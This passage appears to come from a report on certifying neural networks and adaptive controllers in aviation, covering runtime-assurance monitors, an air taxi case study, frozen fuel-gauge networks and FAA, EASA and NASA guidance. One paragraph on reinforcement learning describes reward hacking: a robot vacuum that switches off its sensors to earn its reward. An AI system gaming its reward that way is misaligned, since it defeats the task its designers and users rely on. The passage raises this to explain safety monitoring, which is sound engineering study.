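Suppose an aircraft must stay above 500 feet and is descending at 50 feet a second. The monitor and switch take half a second to act, during which the aircraft drops 25 feet, and it drops another 100 feet before the backup stops the descent. The monitor must therefore trigger the switch by 500 + 25 + 100 = 625 feet, plus a margin for measurement error.

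A fixed threshold of 625 feet would fail in a faster descent. If the backup slows the aircraft at the same constant rate, doubling the speed to 100 feet a second quadruples the height lost in the recovery to 400 feet. The aircraft loses another 50 feet during the delay, so the threshold must rise to 950 feet.

The complex function could also speed up the descent during the delay. If it accelerated the aircraft downwards at 1 g for that half-second, a descent that began at 50 feet a second would reach about 66 feet a second. The aircraft would lose 29 feet before the switch acted and 175 feet afterwards, so the threshold would have to be about 704 feet.

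Peterson and colleagues describe three nested regions that account for these effects. The figures in the table are for the aircraft in the illustration, descending at 50 feet a second.

| Region | Condition | Height in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | The aircraft is safe now | Above 500 feet |
| Type II | If the backup took over now, the aircraft would stay in Type I | Above 600 feet |
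| Type III | Whatever the complex function commands before the switch can act, the aircraft will stay in Type II | Above about 704 feet |

The monitor triggers the switch when the aircraft leaves the Type III region. To define that region, engineers need to know what the complex function could make the aircraft do, but not what it is likely to do. The method's main attraction is that it therefore lets them limit a neural network or adaptive controller whose behaviour they cannot predict.

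The drawback of runtime assurance is that the backup will sometimes take over when the complex function would have flown safely. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. A wider margin makes it harder to keep false alarms within that rate.

### An air taxi that lands itself

Peterson and colleagues applied the method to an electric air taxi for a pilot and four passengers, based on a concept from the ride-hailing company Uber. The aircraft has tilting propellers on its wingtips and extra rotors for vertical flight. The complex function is an automatic landing program. If the monitor intervenes, the backup brings the aircraft to a hover within two seconds. The pilot can then land using a simpler control mode in which the stick sets the aircraft's velocity.

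The monitor checks the aircraft ten times a second. It has to keep the aircraft at least 100 feet from any wall and out of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. These requirements can conflict when the aircraft approaches a wall while descending quickly, because braking hard could remove the forward speed that was keeping it out of vortex ring state.

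To find the boundaries, the team treated the aircraft as a single point that can accelerate instantly at up to 2 g horizontally and 1 g vertically. Under these assumptions, and ignoring the vortex, an aircraft approaching a wall at 40 feet a second could safely continue to about 121 feet before the backup took over. That is very optimistic for an air taxi carrying passengers. At a gentler quarter of a g, braking from the same speed would take about 99 feet and five seconds, well over the two-second limit. The team acknowledged that a real application would have to account for aerodynamics, slow actuators and other effects the model omitted.

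Even this simple model had no convenient formula for the Type III boundary. The team simulated the worst command the landing program could give from many starting states, followed each time by the backup's recovery, and fitted a polynomial to the results. The fit was close on average. But the monitor only has to determine which side of the boundary the aircraft is on, and a small average error does not rule out a wrong result at some state between the simulated ones.

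This is a smaller version of the coverage problem Honeywell faced with learned gains. Engineers no longer have to cover every value the complex function might learn, but they still have to cover every state the aircraft might be in. The boundary in the example depends on forward speed, vertical speed and distance from the wall. A real one would also depend on rotor behaviour, structural loads, actuator limits, available power and nearby traffic. These are at least physical quantities that aircraft engineers know how to measure and test.

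The design also depends on the pilot. Peterson and colleagues expected air taxi companies to start with highly trained pilots, who could take over after a switch, and later to employ pilots with much less training. The companies could collect data on the landing program during the early flights, then certify it as a primary system for the later ones. Runtime assurance would therefore postpone verifying the program for the pilots who need it most, and the flight data might make verification easier.

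### How much work the monitor saved

The team counted the activities that DO-178C and its model-based supplement would require for each design. The conventional version and the version with runtime assurance both needed another 110 activities at the aircraft and system levels during initial development.

| Software activities | Conventional design | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| First development at level C | 880 | 848 |
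| First development at level A | 1,024 | 983 |
| Later update at level A | 464 | 60 |

The case study used level C because the standards accepted for aeroplanes of this size require nothing higher, even for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Helicopter rules or EASA's special condition for vertical take-off aircraft could require level A. With runtime assurance, the landing program drops to level D in both cases, while the monitor and backup stay at level C or A.

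Runtime assurance reduces first development by only 32 activities, or about 4%, all because the landing program can be developed at level D instead of level C. In the conventional design, each of the flight computer's two lanes runs a copy of the program, and the computer compares the results. Each copy needs 55 activities at level C. With runtime assurance, a monitor that also needs 55 activities replaces one copy, and the remaining copy needs only 23 at level D.

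Even this small saving is uncertain. Peterson and colleagues give every activity equal weight and assign the monitor as many activities as the software that formats messages for the data bus. They concede that defining the monitor's boundaries will take substantial effort, which they did not measure. For the most critical uses, they sketch a design with a monitor in each lane, but their level A total includes only one monitor. A second would add 64 activities and bring the total to 1,047, more than the conventional design needs.

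The result for updates is more convincing. When a company improves the landing program, it must redo work in both lanes of the conventional design. With runtime assurance, the monitor doesn't change, because its boundaries already allow for the worst command the program could give. The comparison is slightly uneven because it assumes that the software dividing commands among the rotors is rewritten in the conventional design but only rechecked with runtime assurance. If that software were treated the same way in both, the conventional design would still require 437 activities, compared with 60 for runtime assurance. The advantage disappears if the update also changes the aircraft, its sensors or the backup, because the old boundaries may then be wrong.

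The activity counts also leave out a safety benefit. If two lanes run the same landing program, a design error in it affects both, but the monitor, like the co-pilot's pervasive monitor, could detect the error's effect on the flight.

### Why the monitor must be independent

Suppose a complex function produces a hazardous output once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such output in a million. An undetected hazardous output then occurs once in a billion hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour). This meets the strictest target in civil aviation without anyone having to show that the complex function is very reliable.

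The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that one hazardous output in 1,000 results from a false altitude reading, and that the monitor uses the same reading. The monitor will miss all of these, however good its software is, so undetected hazardous outputs will occur at least once in a million hours, 1,000 times the target rate.

The backup also has to be reliable. If it failed once in every 10,000 times it was needed, the aircraft would be left without a safe command once in ten million hours, even with a perfect monitor, which is 100 times the target rate.

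A monitor would also lose its independence if it shared a computer or power supply with the complex function, or if both made the same misreading, which was the risk with the co-pilot's monitor. Honeywell's proposed monitors for stability and convergence could lose their independence if the turbulence that upset the learning also made their readings unreliable.

Peterson and colleagues list questions that designers must answer about such common failures, and their own air taxi has two potential sources of them. One copy of the backup runs on the same computer as the landing program, so the operating system must keep a fault in the program from using up the backup's memory or processing time. The landing program and the backup may also send commands through identical copies of the lower-level control software. A design error in that software could affect both, which is one reason the backup's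 copy must meet the higher assurance level.

The monitor and switch can also create new hazards. They might jam, act too late, or jolt the aircraft when control is transferred. The team wanted designers to analyse the complete arrangement assuming that the complex function behaves as badly as it can.

### Rushby's objection for damaged aircraft

In the air taxi, the backup controller is more thoroughly verified than the primary one. Designers might reverse these roles so that a conventional controller flies the aircraft normally and an adaptive one takes over after damage, such as the loss of part of a wing. Peterson and colleagues call this a last-ditch effort and suggest that the adaptive controller might count as optional safety equipment, which the manufacturer would not rely on to reach the required failure rate.

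In his slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby calls an automatic switch to an adaptive controller for a damaged aircraft "impossible to certify" and adds that pilots would never use a manual switch. Certification would require assumptions about the damage, and he thinks useful ones are almost impossible to state. For example, a control surface might have come off cleanly or might still be attached and flapping. Jacklin had reached a similar view about listing the ways a wing might break.

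Reversing the roles also makes a false alarm more dangerous. In the air taxi, a false alarm interrupts a landing but gives control to the better-verified software. With an adaptive backup, as in Honeywell's design, it gives control to the less-verified software. Calling the adaptive controller optional does not remove this risk. The manufacturer might not have to show that the controller would save a damaged aircraft, but would still have to show that it would not endanger an undamaged one.

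Rushby's 2009 paper on safety cases was more optimistic, since it proposed monitoring the conventional controller's assumptions and switching to the adaptive one when an assumption failed. Such a monitor might show that the conventional controller could no longer be trusted, but not that the adaptive controller could handle that particular damage any better.

Keeping the adaptive controller on all the time does not avoid the problem either. In a Simplex design, the conventional controller limits what the adaptive one can do. Engineers calculated those limits for an intact aircraft, so they may be wrong after serious damage. The system would then have to remove them, and deciding when to do so is as hard as deciding when to switch.

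The objection does not apply to an adaptive controller that works inside the guardrail of an intact aircraft. Rushby finds this use attractive for improving trim, which saves fuel, and for reducing gain scheduling. An aircraft may have as many as 30 sets of gains, and engineers must certify each one and the transitions between them. Far fewer sets might be enough if the conventional controllers only had to be safe and the adaptive controller provided the performance.

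It also allows automatic recovery from upsets, such as a spin or an extreme bank, when the aircraft is undamaged. Rushby would use an outer control loop programmed with aerobatic manoeuvres, without changing the primary controls. Barron Associates built a similar system for unmanned aircraft. It first slows the rotation, then returns the aircraft to nearly level flight and hands control back to the normal controller. The potential benefit is large. Peterson and colleagues cite a NASA study in which upsets contributed to 98 of 126 loss-of-control accidents between 1979 and 2009.

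### A neural network that steers on the runway

The air taxi was hypothetical, but Collins Aerospace demonstrated runtime assurance with a real neural network in a DARPA programme. The network steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway by using camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Three conventional monitors make their own estimates using GPS, a standard image-processing program that looks for the line, and an inertial sensor that measures acceleration. The system continually picks the estimate with the smallest expected error.

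If the predicted path comes too close to the edge, the system first orders the aircraft to slow down. At half the speed, the aircraft needs about a quarter of the distance to brake, and the network and the monitors have more time to improve their estimates. If slowing down is not enough, the system orders a halt. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, and the system uses this to decide when it can return to normal speed.

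Collins Aerospace deliberately trained the network badly to provoke failures. In one test, a network trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and in another, a network trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both tests and kept the aircraft safe. The company's slides don't give the number of runs or how often the monitors stopped the aircraft unnecessarily, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

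The three position monitors are also less independent than they look. The vision monitor can reset the position that the GPS monitor uses, and the inertial monitor takes its starting position from one of the other two. If the vision monitor mistook a painted edge for the centre line, all three could have the same wrong position. Glare or fog could affect both the vision monitor and the neural network, since both depend on camera images.

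Collins engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and orders the aircraft to slow or stop, with a proof that the software was correct. They also checked the architecture with AGREE, the tool later applied to the prototype co-pilot. Their slides do not establish whether engineers can always make the monitors and the backup simpler to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because stopping is usually safe, except on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. The team planned to move on to collision avoidance and decisions about whether to abandon a take-off or landing, where stopping may not be possible.

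### How much assurance the complex function still needs

The 2021 ASTM standard allows designers to use functions that have not gone through DO-178C or similar processes. NASA's later recommendations are stricter. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), Brat and Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center write that using runtime assurance does not remove the obligation to assure the complex function. They wrote mainly to inform the FAA and the committees that draft industry standards.

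In their view, runtime assurance should be simpler than the function it monitors and should not interfere with it. Its level of assurance should match the severity of the worst accident it is meant to prevent, and should never be lower than that of the complex function. The monitor should be as independent as possible, and conditions that make the complex function fail must not also disable the monitor. Engineers should confirm that the aircraft flies only in conditions the monitor's designers assumed, and record data for analysis after each flight.

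The two documents' positions are closer than they first appear. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. Brat and Pai reply that anyone would use assurance objectives to determine whether the design is poor. They also note that runtime assurance leaves some questions about machine learning unanswered.

Their position fits the probability argument better. The figure of one hazardous output in 1,000 hours is a claim about the complex function that needs supporting evidence. If the function produced one every hour instead, the same monitor would let through one every million hours. If a company knows nothing about its complex function, the monitor and backup would have to meet the whole target by themselves.

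Peterson and colleagues keep the landing program at level D, although they say it could be developed to any level. They also report that Rockwell Collins and SIFT, in their survey, expected some adaptive controllers to become certifiable with runtime assurance after minor changes to the standards. The standards would have to accept less-assured functions inside a highly assured system and let engineers reason about a level of assurance that changes during flight.

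When the 2020 report appeared, the FAA was still drafting policy on runtime assurance for small aeroplanes and told applicants who wanted to use it to coordinate with its Small Airplane Standards Branch. A year later, ASTM wrote that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active. According to the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), since May 2025 the agency has accepted another ASTM standard, F3264-24, with some changes, as a way to meet the rules for small aeroplanes. Peterson and colleagues based their case study on an earlier edition of F3264, which sets out how to certify such an aeroplane as a whole. The FAA's acceptance of F3264-24 does not by itself approve the use of F3269 to justify less work on a complex function.

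## Networks trained before flight and then frozen

Most of the difficulties in Honeywell's study came from software that changes during flight. Engineers can avoid such changes by training a neural network on the ground, fixing its parameters and installing it like any other program. Honeywell left these frozen networks out of its detailed analysis, but NASA Langley had examined one in the opening phase of the same study. Regulators now plan to approve frozen networks before other kinds of learned software.

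### The fuel-measurement network

The network estimated how much fuel was in an aircraft's tanks. Goodrich, an aircraft equipment maker, developed it with Barron Associates, which later contributed to the NASA report on runtime assurance. Sensors in the tanks give signals that vary with the fuel level, but engineers cannot derive a formula for the amount of fuel because the tanks have irregular shapes and the signals do not rise in proportion to the fuel.

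The conventional solution is a lookup table. Engineers run a detailed computer model of the fuel system under many conditions and store the results, and the aircraft interpolates between them. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the table needs a great deal of memory because every sensor adds a dimension to it. It also treats the sensors as unrelated, although their readings usually rise and fall together. With six sensors and 20 values for each, a table would have 20⁶, or 64 million, entries. A network with six inputs, 20 neurons in one hidden layer and one output would have 161 parameters. (These sizes are only illustrative.)

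Goodrich and Barron Associates used the same detailed model to generate training data, which paired sensor readings with the correct fuel quantity. For each pair, the training program compared the network's output with the correct quantity, then worked backwards through the layers, changing each weight to reduce the error. It repeated this until the error was acceptably small for all the inputs. Before fixing the parameters, the engineers also checked the network against separate verification data, because a network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on others.

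A network that gives correct outputs at every tested reading can still be wrong between them. Two neurons with large weights might almost cancel at every tested reading but produce a spike between two of them, making the fuel gauge jump. Goodrich and Barron Associates therefore devised an analysis that proved the network's nonlinear behaviour between tested readings was bounded.

Wilkinson and colleagues do not give the calculation, but such a proof can use a limit on how fast the network's output changes. Suppose the network has one input, a sensor signal between 0 and 1. Engineers calculate from the weights that the output can never change faster than 6,000 kg per unit of signal, and they know that the true quantity never changes faster than 4,000 kg per unit. If they test at intervals of 0.001, every possible reading is within 0.0005 of a tested one. Over that distance, the output can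 change by at most 3 kg and the true quantity by at most 2 kg. If the output is within 10 kg of the true quantity at every tested reading, it is therefore within 15 kg everywhere.

This takes 1,001 tests for one sensor. The same spacing with six sensors would take about 10¹⁸ tests, so analyzing a real tank would require more than a dense grid of tests.

Wilkinson and colleagues drew five safety considerations from the example, for any system that learns during development and stays fixed in operation.

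| What developers should show | What this means for the fuel network |
|---|---|
| The training data represent the intended behaviour completely and correctly | The detailed model is accurate for every condition in which the gauge must work |
| Independent data confirm that training reached an acceptable solution | The network gives correct quantities for readings it did not train on |
| Nonlinear behaviour does not endanger the aircraft anywhere in the operating range | The error stays within limits between test points too |
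| The network cannot start learning again in operation | The developers have disabled the training process |
| The design deals with the hazards of a similar conventional system | The gauge responds safely to a failed sensor, for example |

The second item offers less protection than it seems to if the verification data come from the same model as the training data. If that model gives the wrong quantity in a steep turn, the network will learn the error, and verification won't catch it because the verification data contain it too. A lookup table built from the model would have the same fault. Only measurements from a real tank would reveal the problem.

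Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that a fixed network raises much the same concerns as conventional software, provided engineers have thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. This conclusion is reasonable for a fuel gauge, which has few inputs and a model that can supply the right answer for any of them. But a network that reads camera images has many inputs and no such model.

### What the ARIAS project found about verifying machine learning

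The 2018 report on the automated co-pilot covered a wider range of learned functions. Alves and colleagues considered how engineers could verify supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

Their main concern about supervised learning was whether the training set is large and representative enough. They cite a case in which superficially similar training sets led to accuracies of 58% and 92%, and they knew of no strong guarantee that a set is big enough. Airliners also have to survive circumstances so rare that no practical training set is likely to contain them. Another problem is that training usually minimises the distance between the output and the right answer, whatever the consequences of a mistake. A typical error measure gives the same score to a fuel gauge that reads 500 kg too low and one that reads 500 kg too high, although the first may cause an unnecessary diversion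 and the second may let the engines run dry.

In most applications, unsupervised learning has no correct answers to test against. Alves and colleagues expected it to be of little use for controlling aircraft but promising for monitoring other learned functions. Such a monitor can learn an envelope around a function's training inputs, then check in flight whether a new input lies inside it. Suppose the fuel network was trained on nearly full tanks with the nose up and nearly empty tanks with the nose down. A single envelope covering both ranges would also accept full tanks with the nose down, a combination missing from the training data. Separate envelopes would reject it. The algorithm that Alves and colleagues describe always encloses the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the envelopes are tight or that the data cover every condition the aircraft will meet.

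With reinforcement learning, developers have to express what they want as a reward, and the system may find a way to earn the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean until its sensors detect no dirt could switch off its sensors. Engineers can often add a monitor that blocks unsafe actions. In one method, they calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the system chooses only among those. This requires an accurate model of the surroundings, and the restrictions can interfere with learning.

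#### Proofs about a network

Each neuron outputs *f*(*w*₁*i*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*i*ₙ), where *i*₁ to *i*ₙ are its inputs, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are its weights and *f* is an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLU neurons is linear within each of many regions of its inputs, so a program can prove properties of the network one region at a time.

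A small network with the output ReLU(*x*) − 2ReLU(*x* − 0.5), for inputs from 0 to 1, can be checked in two cases. Below 0.5, the second term is zero, so the output is *x*. From 0.5 upwards, the output is *x* − 2(*x* − 0.5), or 1 − *x*. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5 for any input in the range, including those between test points. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of these cases, and Alves and colleagues considered it "quite practical" to verify properties of large networks.

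They thought it was harder to decide which properties to prove, because few learned functions have a specification independent of their training data. They described the collision-avoidance algorithm ACAS Xu as a rare exception, and said researchers use it so often for that reason.

Adversarial examples show what can go wrong without a specification. Changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can make a network classify it as a birdcage, although a person sees no difference. An envelope check might miss the change because the new picture is close to the training data. The larger worry is that the network may rely on features people ignore, so an ordinary input could mislead it too.

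Alves and colleagues suggest using a solver to prove that no such example exists within a small distance of chosen training images. They also propose having several differently trained networks vote, and comparing classifications across successive frames. If a car's camera has identified a stop sign in several consecutive frames, the system can ignore a "birdcage" classification unless it persists. Most of their remedies work during operation because learned systems usually lack the design documents that conventional verification relies on.

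### Intended behaviour contained in data

A frozen network has only one learned state, so it no longer matters that Honeywell had no measure of learned-state coverage. The network's inputs are as varied as before, however, and developers still have to specify what it should do with them.

Each example used to train a network acts as a very small requirement, for instance that one set of six sensor readings means 4,120 kg of fuel. Nobody writes low-level requirements for the network's weights. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, engineers can often trace a network to its requirements only by showing that it behaves as specified.

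A mistake in the data therefore becomes a mistake in the requirements. If the people labelling images mark some taxiways as runways, a network that learns to do the same still meets its detailed requirements. Reviewers can read every line of a written specification, but they are unlikely to check a million images as closely.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, concluded that existing aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning models because data specify the models' behaviour, their outputs are uncertain, and inspecting their internal workings reveals little. They worked through a small example, ADIMA, which identifies the lights connected to an aircraft computer. It measures how the voltage across each light changes with the current and compares the curve with laboratory measurements. One network rejects unfamiliar devices, and another identifies the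 type of LED.

A mistake could produce the wrong colour in the cabin or, if the system powers a device that is not an LED, possibly start a fire. A written requirement can list the acceptable lights, but the system's tolerance for differences between an ageing LED and a new one depends on the measurements.

ADIMA complied with EASA's proposed development process and met key objectives. Many other objectives did not apply because they concern how people work with AI. Luettig and colleagues also tried Overarching Properties, which the GE team applied for the FAA. The three properties are that the defined behaviour is what people want (intent), that the system implements it (correctness), and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Writing an argument based on these properties exposed several ways it could fail, which supports the recommendation by Alves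 and colleagues that someone actively try to defeat an assurance case.

### NASA's 2024 recommendations

NASA addressed frozen networks directly in May 2024 in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. The paper covers networks that developers train offline by supervised learning and do not change in service, such as the fuel network. Agogino, Brat and colleagues wrote it to inform the FAA and the committees that draft industry standards.

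The studies treat data as instances of the requirements on a network's behaviour, so the data must have the qualities engineers look for in written requirements. Developers first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions the network must handle. For a network that finds runways, this might include ranges of distance, light and weather. The data must then cover that domain, reflect how often different conditions occur, relate to the intended use, and have accurate labels.

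These aims can conflict. If one landing in 1,000 involves a blocked runway, a network that always reports a clear runway is right 99.9% of the time. Developers may therefore train a network on equal numbers of clear and blocked runways. Agogino and colleagues consider this desirable for this kind of problem, although the training data then no longer represent real landings. Agogino and colleagues also want the test data to follow the same distribution as the training data. The test set would then contain too many blocked runways as well, and developers would have to correct the measured error rate before applying it to real flights.

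Agogino and colleagues look for two main properties in the network itself. Generalisability is the network's ability to perform as required on new inputs from its domain. Developers estimate it by comparing the error on the training data with the error on separate test data. The test data must be independent of the training data. If developers put alternate frames from one landing video into the training and test sets, each test image has a near-copy in the training set, and the network will seem to generalise better than it does. Robustness is the network's ability to keep behaving as intended when an input changes within set limits, for example because of sensor noise.

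#### Which of the 2018 limits have moved

Alves and colleagues wanted a way to measure how well training data cover what matters, and there has been some progress. Agogino and colleagues describe one measure that starts from a requirement written in formal logic. Suppose a network must call for a go-around if the runway is blocked or the visibility is below 800 metres. The data would need one example in which only the blockage makes the go-around necessary and another in which only the low visibility does. This resembles modified condition/decision coverage but applies to the data instead of the code. A model checker can generate missing examples.

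In adaptive stress testing, a learning program varies the disturbances in a simulation to find ones that make the system under test fail. This finds rare failures more efficiently than random testing, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

Researchers have made only slight progress on the lack of independent specifications. They can extract rules from a trained network, or find patterns in its neurons that correspond to ideas such as "runway ahead", and then check requirements written in those terms. A check based on neuron patterns is only as reliable as the match between the pattern and the idea. Agogino and colleagues say that developers can readily trace inputs such as airspeed and altitude to the operational design domain, but that tracing data with many dimensions, such as images, remains a known gap.

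They are less optimistic about formal proofs than Alves and colleagues were, reporting that size and complexity still limit the verification of large networks. There has been little progress on the problem of very rare events. Developers can determine how well a network generalises only by experiment, and the usual measures of performance are averages that are hard to relate to an aircraft's safety targets.

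#### What the recommendations leave out

The recommendations closely match the first four of the five considerations from the fuel network and add much more detail about data. They also endorse monitors and backup functions, as the runtime assurance study did. But the main text cites none of the contractor studies, so the resemblance is not evidence that those studies influenced the recommendations.

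Agogino and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough for each design assurance level. They also acknowledge that the reasoning connecting their evidence to their assurance aims is still implicit, a criticism Rushby had made of DO-178B. Unless that reasoning is explicit, an authority cannot easily judge whether strong test results make up for an incomplete data set.

### A common position from industry

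Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the American and European approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, which appears to date from 2025. In their account, the FAA starts from individual applications, while EASA starts from general guidance. They warn that manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

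They recommend that the regulators finish a joint industry standard and endorse it as they did DO-178C. Until then, the FAA and EASA should run joint pilot projects, use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings, and publish clearer interim guidance. Their employers would benefit from a single approval, but the argument holds regardless, because producing two sets of evidence for the same network would not necessarily make it safer.

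The paper repeats several concerns from the 2015 survey that Cofer co-wrote, including requirements, traceability and structural coverage, but cites neither that survey nor any of the other contractor studies.

#### The FAA's "learned" and "learning" systems

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will concentrate on learned systems. The roadmap's distinction matches Langley's between networks trained during development and networks that learn in service, and it fits the condition that a fixed network must not start learning again. Honeywell, by contrast, chose an adaptive controller, a type of system the FAA has deferred.

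The FAA agrees with Honeywell about starting from existing methods and plans to add new ones only where the existing ones are clearly inadequate. In its roadmap, the FAA also warns against personifying AI and holds designers and developers accountable for it. This position fits poorly with the licensing proposal from NASA's 2016 workshop.

The FAA already has some experience with a neural network that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend a cruising altitude. The compact network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a document setting out how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the assurance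 requirements.

This is an advance on 2018, but a technically easy case. Like the fuel network, the altitude function replaces a known calculation, so developers can presumably check its outputs against the original algorithm. They have no equivalent algorithm for checking a network that recognises runways.

The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished network: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, statistical confidence in the output, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. The last two closely match Langley's concerns about behaviour between test points and the integrity of the training data.

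#### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach gives more weight to how developers produce the network. It calls for learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the network meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code and tests leading back up to the whole system. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the network and verifying it, making the diagram a W.

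The guidance covers most of what is in Langley's five considerations. Developers must check the quality of the data, test on independent data, and keep the final network fixed and under configuration control. They must also show that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded its behaviour.

One objective requires a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. If a network makes errors on 1% of 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 2.2%. This bound holds only if the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. A bound of 2.2% may be enough for an advisory function, but it is far above one failure in a billion.

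Honeywell concluded that no major change was necessary, but EASA's learning assurance is a substantial addition to existing methods. EASA also covers two subjects missing from Langley's list: explanations that developers and users can understand, and data recording for monitoring and accident investigation.

For now, EASA accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. It does not let developers assume a lower level for a network just because it is part of a larger system. That is stricter than the approach in the runtime assurance study, where a monitor allowed the landing program to drop to level D. Ryan reported that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.

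### The draft joint standard

The standard that Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to adopt is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe. The two organisations formed a joint committee in 2019. It began by reviewing the gaps in existing standards, in a document published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the review found traditional development assurance insufficient by itself.

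The draft adds a machine-learning stage between the system standard ARP4754B and the software standard DO-178C, and leaves both unchanged. System engineers assign requirements to a component that contains the network and the software that processes its inputs and outputs. Another team then manages the data, trains the network and verifies it before handing it over for conventional implementation. This partly agrees with Honeywell, which wanted to settle an adaptive system's essential properties before the software team began work, but expected to need a smaller addition than this new stage.

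The committee has agreed on guidance only for levels C and D. Those levels would include an advisory altitude function but not a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

EASA was mainly worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking, while the FAA objected that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The FAA's objection has some merit, because training involves chance, and the same careful process can produce both a good network and a poor one. Evaluation alone is not enough either, since a good test score means little if the test images leaked into the training data.

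Alves and colleagues would probably agree with the FAA on this point, since they wanted engineers to show that the system has particular properties and to argue explicitly how those properties relate to safety. Overarching Properties provides such an argument, whereas the EASA guidance and the draft standard rely mainly on processes and objectives, as DO-178C does.

EUROCAE opened a draft of ED-324 for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That August, the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). It is unclear whether the standard has since appeared. Even after publication, the FAA and EASA would each have to recognise it before developers could rely on it as they do on DO-178C.

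Some of the accompanying work will take longer. EUROCAE's list of working-group documents gives June 2027 as the target for a volume of supporting information. The committee has set the same date for an analysis of what the standard would still need in order to cover reinforcement learning.
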